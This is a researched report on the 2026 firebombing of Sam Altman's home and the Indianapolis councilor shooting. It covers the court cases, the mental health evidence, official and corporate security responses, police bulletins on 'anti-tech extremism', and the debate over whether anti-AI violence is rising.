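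The threats he reportedly made at OpenAI might help prosecutors, because the guards said he wanted to kill anyone inside the building, which would suggest he did not care whom he killed. But he made the threats at another building more than an hour later, and the complaint only summarizes his words. Prosecutors did not charge him with attempting to murder anyone at the headquarters.

### The evidence about his mental health

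Ward described her client's condition more specifically over time. After his first court appearance, on 14 April, she said he had a history of autism and mental illness and had acted in "an acute mental health crisis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His parents called him "a loving person who has been suffering recently from a mental illness crisis". They said they had been trying to get him effective treatment and that he had never been arrested before.

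In May, Ward told the court that Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and had received more than one diagnosis. In July, she said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Jenkins had rejected the idea in April, saying there was no evidence of mental health issues. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be" and pursued it diligently. That early assessment looks less secure now. If the February treatment is confirmed, his lawyers did not invent his illness after the arrest. But the treatment would not establish how ill he was on 10 April, and his first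 known talk of attacking executives came in January, before he saw the psychiatrist.

Outsiders can't judge the diagnoses because the medical evidence is not public. Even prosecutors had not seen all of it by the bail hearing, where they complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Trevisan called the redactions misleading. Ward replied that she had handed over what she intended to use and did not have to disclose more until 30 days before trial.

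Some of Ward's public statements are hard to accept. On 5 May she told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and that he had acted out of a crisis rather than "any desire to harm". He had warned people about AI in public, but in January he also sent a reporter a private message about attacking technology executives.

An illness would not automatically excuse him. California allows evidence of a mental disorder to help decide whether a defendant actually formed the intent to kill, but a psychotic person can still intend to kill, and can also plan carefully. If a delusion made him believe he had to kill Altman to save humanity, it would explain why he intended to kill, but he would still have intended it. Insanity is a separate plea, for which he would have to show that he did not understand what he was doing or could not tell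 that it was wrong. There are no reports that he has entered that plea.

Doctors would also need to separate any delusions from Moreno-Gama's opinions. Fear of extinction from AI is not evidence of psychosis, since leading researchers share it. Autism would not explain the attack either. Defense experts would need to point to other evidence, such as hallucinations or an unshakable belief that he had a special role.

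### Mental health diversion

Under California's mental health diversion law, a judge can suspend the prosecution of some defendants while they receive treatment, for up to two years in a felony case. If the defendant does well, the judge dismisses the charges, and the defendant avoids both trial and conviction.

To qualify for diversion, a defendant needs a recent diagnosis of a recognized mental disorder, and the disorder must have been a significant factor in the alleged crime. The judge must also find that the symptoms would respond to treatment and that the defendant would not pose an unreasonable danger to the public if treated in the community. Diversion is available for attempted murder but not for murder. In 2024, a judge granted it to a Bay Area doctor accused of trying to kill his wife and two children by driving them off a cliff. By July 2026, a judge had dismissed the attempted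 murder charges against him, ABC7 San Francisco reported.

At Moreno-Gama's hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis for diversion, but Ward told reporters afterward that the defense was not pursuing it "at this time". The published reports give no reason, but several are plausible. A judge had already found him too dangerous to release, so it would be hard to persuade the court that he could be treated safely in the community. To seek diversion, his lawyers would also have to disclose more of the medical evidence they were withholding from prosecutors.

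The federal case may be the biggest obstacle to diversion. State diversion would not stop it, and the federal property charge carries at least five years in prison. Even if a California judge agreed to diversion, Moreno-Gama could remain in federal custody and be unable to join an outside treatment program. His lawyers might do better to challenge the attempted murder charges first and negotiate afterward. They could still ask for diversion at any point before trial.

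### The hearings, and where the case stands

Moreno-Gama first appeared in San Francisco Superior Court on 14 April. Judge Kenneth Wine ordered him held as a danger to the public. At the request of Moreno-Gama's lawyers, Wine postponed the arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges. Bloomberg Government reported that Wine also barred him from contacting or approaching Altman, OpenAI or other AI executives if he were released.

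Moreno-Gama first appeared in federal court on 1 May. Prosecutors asked Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson to detain him. His federal public defender, Jodi Linker, did not ask for his release because he was already in custody, but she reserved the right to do so later. Hixson set a federal preliminary hearing for 12 May.

On 5 May, Ward entered not guilty pleas for Moreno-Gama in state court. The judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation and set a hearing later that month to discuss the results, which do not appear to be public. If a judge had found him unable to understand the proceedings or help his lawyers, the state case would normally have stopped while he received treatment, but it was still moving forward in July.

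The fullest argument over his detention came at the bail hearing, which probably took place on 12 May. Ward asked the court to release him without bail or set bail at $10,000. She told Wine that Moreno-Gama's mother had moved to support him during the case and that churches in Texas and locally were offering help. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire. Trevisan called the suggestion of special treatment "offensive and untrue" and said it was "frankly luck" that nobody had been hurt.

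Wine kept Moreno-Gama in jail after finding clear and convincing evidence of danger, citing the violence and the "lengthy" preparation. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but said that he had to protect the public. He called it "extraordinary" for anyone to throw a firebomb at a home, "no matter how incompetently", according to Courthouse News. Because he was ruling only on bail, Wine did not have to decide whether Moreno-Gama was guilty or had intended to kill.

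The state preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was due on 15 May. It had not taken place by 8 July, when the court set it for 19 August after Moreno-Gama agreed to more time. Prosecutors need much less evidence at the hearing than at trial, but the judge can throw out individual counts. The hearing would be the defense's first real chance to challenge the count involving the guard.

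No account of what happened on 19 August appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the hearing took place and, if it did, which charges survived. No trial date, plea agreement or grant of diversion has been publicly reported since then. There also appears to be no published account of the federal preliminary hearing due on 12 May. Prosecutors can avoid such a hearing by obtaining a grand jury indictment, and the two sides can agree to postpone it, but neither has been reported.

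Both cases are probably still pending, with Moreno-Gama in custody, because a conviction, an acquittal or the dismissal of the attempted murder charges would almost certainly have attracted coverage. Courts often postpone preliminary hearings, so another delay might have gone unreported. No one else appears to have been charged, although in June police were still trying to identify the woman who had called his hotel, SFist reported.

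## Security measures and later violence, April to December 2026

By the end of April 2026, journalists were presenting the Gibson shooting and the 10 April attack as parts of one story. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), a news agency article from AFP, linked the attacks on Altman and Gibson to "existential dread" about AI and growing resentment of the people who promote it. That dread is consistent with what Moreno-Gama wrote, but nobody knows whether the person who shot at Gibson's door felt it.

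Over the following months, local politicians tried to make officials harder to find, and police intelligence units circulated warnings about people hostile to technology. AI companies disclosed very little about how they were protecting themselves.

### Protection for local officials

Indianapolis councilors file an ethics form each year that shows where they live, where they work and whether the city has paid their employer more than $5,000. After the shooting, Democratic councilor Jessica McCormick proposed dropping the home address. Anderson's *Proposal would remove councilors’ home addresses from ethics forms after shooting* (2026) reports that the council's Ethics Committee backed the change 4-1 in late May. The proposal would also remove the addresses from the city's website but leave business addresses and phone numbers public, according to WRTV. The full council was due to consider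 it the following Monday, but the result does not appear to have been reported.

Gibson supported the proposal, though he used to tell constituents that he wanted them to know where he lived. He admitted it was "not a true safeguard", because people can find most addresses on Google. Councilor Michael-Paul Hart pointed out that the addresses would still appear on other forms. Frank Mascari cast the only committee vote against it, saying he was "not going to hide in this low-level political position that I'm in."

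The change might slow down an angry stranger, but it probably would not have protected Gibson. He had lived in the same house for decades, and police have not said how the shooter found it.

The proposal also responded to threats and violence against officials that went well beyond disputes over data centers. Councilor Josh Bain said he had received death threats, pipe bomb threats and threats of swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home). Anderson did not connect those threats to any particular issue. Several states had already moved to hide lawmakers' addresses after a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025.

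Hoodline's *Shots, Threats and Clicks, Indy Pols Weigh Hiding Home Addresses Online* (2026) describes a new Indiana law that makes it a crime to post several pieces of someone's personal information in order to threaten or intimidate them, with heavier penalties when the target is a lawmaker. The legislature almost certainly passed the law before the Gibson shooting, because it normally has to finish its even-year sessions by mid-March.

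Apart from the extra security on the night after the shooting, Indianapolis does not appear to have changed how it runs hearings on data centers. Elsewhere, police were arresting residents at public meetings while local officials faced threats, as Gliha and Freeman reported in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (2026). *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026) reports that by early August, police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centers. Most of them had acted peacefully and broken what Morales called "petty rules", so the number reflects how officials handled protest more than how dangerous the protesters were. Stricter enforcement at meetings would not have protected Gibson, whose attacker came to his house at night.

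The largest change in Indianapolis was the pause on new data centers that the council backed in August. People in the public gallery cheered, and Hart cast the only vote against it, according to *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote* (McDaniel, 2026). Some councilors had wanted Metrobloks to wait for new rules since February, before the shooting, and the pause exempted the Metrobloks project. Both facts weigh against seeing the pause as a reward for the shooting.

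Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, made a similar point about a moratorium in New York State. "Regulation isn't necessarily like concession to grievance," he said at a July event that The National (2026) covered. He thought technology executives too often equated the two.

### What companies did

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any new security measures since the firebombing or published what it spends on protecting Altman. Alphabet and Meta tell shareholders each spring what they spent on executives' security the year before, so their 2026 figures are not due until 2027. Until then, it is hard to know whether the April attacks changed security at either company.

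Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, was developing a "surveillance system" to track anti-AI activists. That term could mean anything from collecting news of planned protests to keeping files on individuals. A company has an ordinary interest in knowing that a crowd will be outside its office, but keeping files on campaigners who have threatened nobody would be much harder to justify.

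AI industry groups have also spent months asking the federal government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a category that includes dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. Boguslaw's unnamed sources expected the main effect to be more surveillance of AI's critics.

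Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gave a different reason for the designation in an August report, arguing that AI needs its own category because almost every other critical sector now depends on it. That argument is reasonable and has little to do with the April attacks. The sources' worry could still be justified, because a designation meant to prevent outages could also give police more information about protesters.

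Better protection for executives could also shift the danger to local officials. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) summarizes Veilleux-Lepage's argument that as prominent targets become harder to reach, attackers may turn to these officials, who have no guards and who approve data centers in particular neighborhoods. The center thought this was already happening, since some of the most threatening language it found online concerned local decisions.

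The theory is plausible, but the April attacks provide little evidence for it. Gibson's attacker struck four days before the firebombing, so new security around Altman can't explain the choice of target. Many companies had increased protection for executives after the killing of Brian Thompson in 2024, but nothing suggests that the Indianapolis shooter had considered attacking an executive. A dispute over one site is enough to explain why someone would target the councilor who supported the project.

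### Warnings from police and federal agencies

Many of the warnings that have become public came from fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. In December 2025, before the April attacks, one of these centers, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center in the Philadelphia Police Department, sent other agencies a bulletin saying that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. The center acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target AI data centers" in the area, but it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", a phrase that can cover ordinary protest, as an indicator of risk. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) gives details of the bulletin.

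The center's examples included an anonymous user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme, and references to the fictional movement against robots in *Dune*. Moreno-Gama's username on PauseAI's server that month came from the same movement. This is weak evidence that the method works, because many people who dislike AI make *Dune* jokes and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Moreno-Gama's clearest warning was a private message, which no search of public posts would have found.

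Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected to the center associating AI skeptics with terrorists. He called the skeptics' concerns "legitimate" and "popular".

In May 2026, WIRED reported that it had obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* reprints a passage in which WIRED wrote that agencies were circulating reports about "anti-technology extremists" and called the category "worryingly broad".

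The wording of some reports supports that criticism. A New York bureau wrote that AI could lead within five years to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity", according to Tom's Hardware. A Western Pennsylvania fusion center named foreign states, criminal groups, homegrown extremists and environmental extremists as possible attackers of data centers, a list so broad that it gives a police officer little idea of whom to look for. A Virginia bulletin was somewhat more specific, warning that anti-government extremists influenced by conspiracy theories might carry out "pre-operational planning" around technology facilities, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*.

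No federal agency appears to have publicly warned specifically about violence against AI companies or data centers. On 27 May, the betting site Polymarket posted that the FBI "warns of rising 'anti-tech extremism'", but WIRED had described internal reports from several agencies.

Only one police agency is known to have circulated the Gibson case itself. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *‘No Data Centers’* (2026) reproduces a news story about the shooting. The center is Maryland's fusion center, so police intelligence staff in another state evidently thought the case relevant to their work, though this doesn't show that they had found a threat in Maryland.

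### Later incidents

Investigators have linked one later plot in the United States to anger about data centers. On 14 June, the White House hosted UFC Freedom 250, a mixed martial arts event. Within days, the Justice Department announced charges against five men over an alleged plan to attack the event and kill government officials and others there, in *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*. The number of defendants later rose to eight, and a grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, indicted them together on two counts, according to the department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies*. The FBI arrested the eighth man, an alleged sniper, in West Virginia. None of the eight appears to have been convicted by early December.

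Data centers were only part of the alleged motive. According to an account of the investigation quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the group held anti-government beliefs and had grievances about data centers and the handling of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Relatives of one suspect told investigators that he had made antisemitic statements and spoken sympathetically about Adolf Hitler. The alleged targets were officials and other people at a sporting event, so calling this simply an anti-AI plot would be misleading.

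A week after the event, an explosion damaged an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of causing it, and his trial is tentatively set for March 2027, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). Prosecutors do not appear to have announced a motive. The attacker may have wanted to stop the data center, damage the power grid or do something else, so the case is not yet evidence of violence against AI.

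### Whether the violence is increasing

After two attacks in five days, no later shooting or firebombing in the United States with a clear anti-AI or anti-data-center motive appears to have come to light by early December.

Small numbers like these are a poor guide to a trend. If such incidents happened at random and averaged three a year, more than a third of years would still have either at most one or at least five. Neither one bad April nor a quiet autumn is therefore enough evidence that the underlying danger has changed.

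Mauro Lubrano, the researcher at the University of Bath, thinks attacks began escalating long before April. His *War Against Technology* (2026) lists a series of them in Europe. In January, the anarchist network Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility for burning power cables in Berlin, which cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and power-hungry AI data centers. On 7 April, the day after the Gibson shooting, attackers used incendiary devices against a university technology center in Pisa, Italy, and electrical facilities near Bourges, France. Anarchist cells that claimed those attacks objected to links between technology, research and war.

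Lubrano described the attacks as "fragmented" and warned against treating them as a coordinated international campaign. He saw people with different beliefs attacking similar targets. His examples show that sabotage of technology was already happening in Europe, but they don't show how fast it is growing. He acknowledged that no comprehensive database of such attacks exists and that researchers have often classified them under other headings, such as environmentalism. If researchers relabel the old cases, as he recommends, the totals will rise even if the violence hasn't increased.

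A network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild emerged in 2011 and attacked scientists and technology, mainly in Latin America. It claimed 48 attacks and has since become less active.

The Soufan Center looked for a trend in online comments about AI, using automated collection and reading by analysts. It found that a "small but growing number" were violent, and that threats to sabotage data centers were the most common kind. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says the Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts, a small fraction of the discussion. The Soufan Center's May analysis gives neither the sample size nor a rate over time, so others can't tell whether people's comments became more violent or more people were simply writing about AI.

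No published count appears to separate threats over data centers from other threats to local officials. Bain's experience suggests that a councilor can receive serious threats without being known for supporting a data center. Data centers may have given a new subject to people who would have threatened officials anyway, and they may also have drawn in people who would otherwise never have done so. A count of all threats to officials could not distinguish between these possibilities unless researchers also recorded what each threat was about.

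Peaceful opposition to data centers is easier to measure than violence. The research firm Data Center Watch found hundreds of local groups active in 42 states by the end of 2025. According to Axios, the Gibson shooting was the first time opposition had turned violent in Marion County, where several projects had met strong resistance. Violence is therefore very rare among opponents of data centers, even if it has become somewhat more common.

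### One phenomenon or several

Researchers also disagree about what they should be counting. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano treats the April attacks as part of anti-technology extremism, which he says ultimately aims to eradicate technology. Neither attack clearly fits that definition. Nothing published shows that Moreno-Gama wanted to get rid of technology in general, and the Indianapolis note mentioned only data centers. Lubrano also cites both cases as examples of attackers without ties to a particular ideology or network, but police have not identified the Indianapolis shooter, so that person's ties are unknown.

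The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against extremist groups, was more cautious. It wrote that two incidents "do not establish a unified movement" and that people with very different complaints and politics oppose AI. An attacker might be a resident angry about a planning decision or a worker who had lost a job to automation. The two would have different targets, and different things might persuade them to stop.

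Lubrano agrees that the violence does not come from any one political side. He objected to a new US counterterrorism strategy that makes far-left terrorism a top priority, because far-right extremists have also attacked technology, including 5G phone networks. One of the suspects in the UFC case reportedly sympathized with Hitler, which supports his point.

The attacks may still be worth studying together. Data centers and AI executives are visible targets for people who feel that nobody is answerable for what AI does to them, which Veilleux-Lepage calls an "accountability gap". In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Jordyn Abrams of George Washington University argued that the blurred line between government and the technology industry makes this worse. If they are right, very different people could attack the same targets for related reasons. This theory is about the conditions for violence,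 however, and according to the Counter Extremism Project, the study behind it was not meant to predict how often violence would occur.

Lubrano, Veilleux-Lepage and the Counter Extremism Project warn against treating lawful critics as extremists. Doing so is unfair and could convince some of them that peaceful protest is useless. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the means to attack and movement toward action, rather than for opposition to AI. Under that approach, Moreno-Gama's private message about attacking technology executives would have deserved attention even though it named nobody, but a joke about *Dune* would not.
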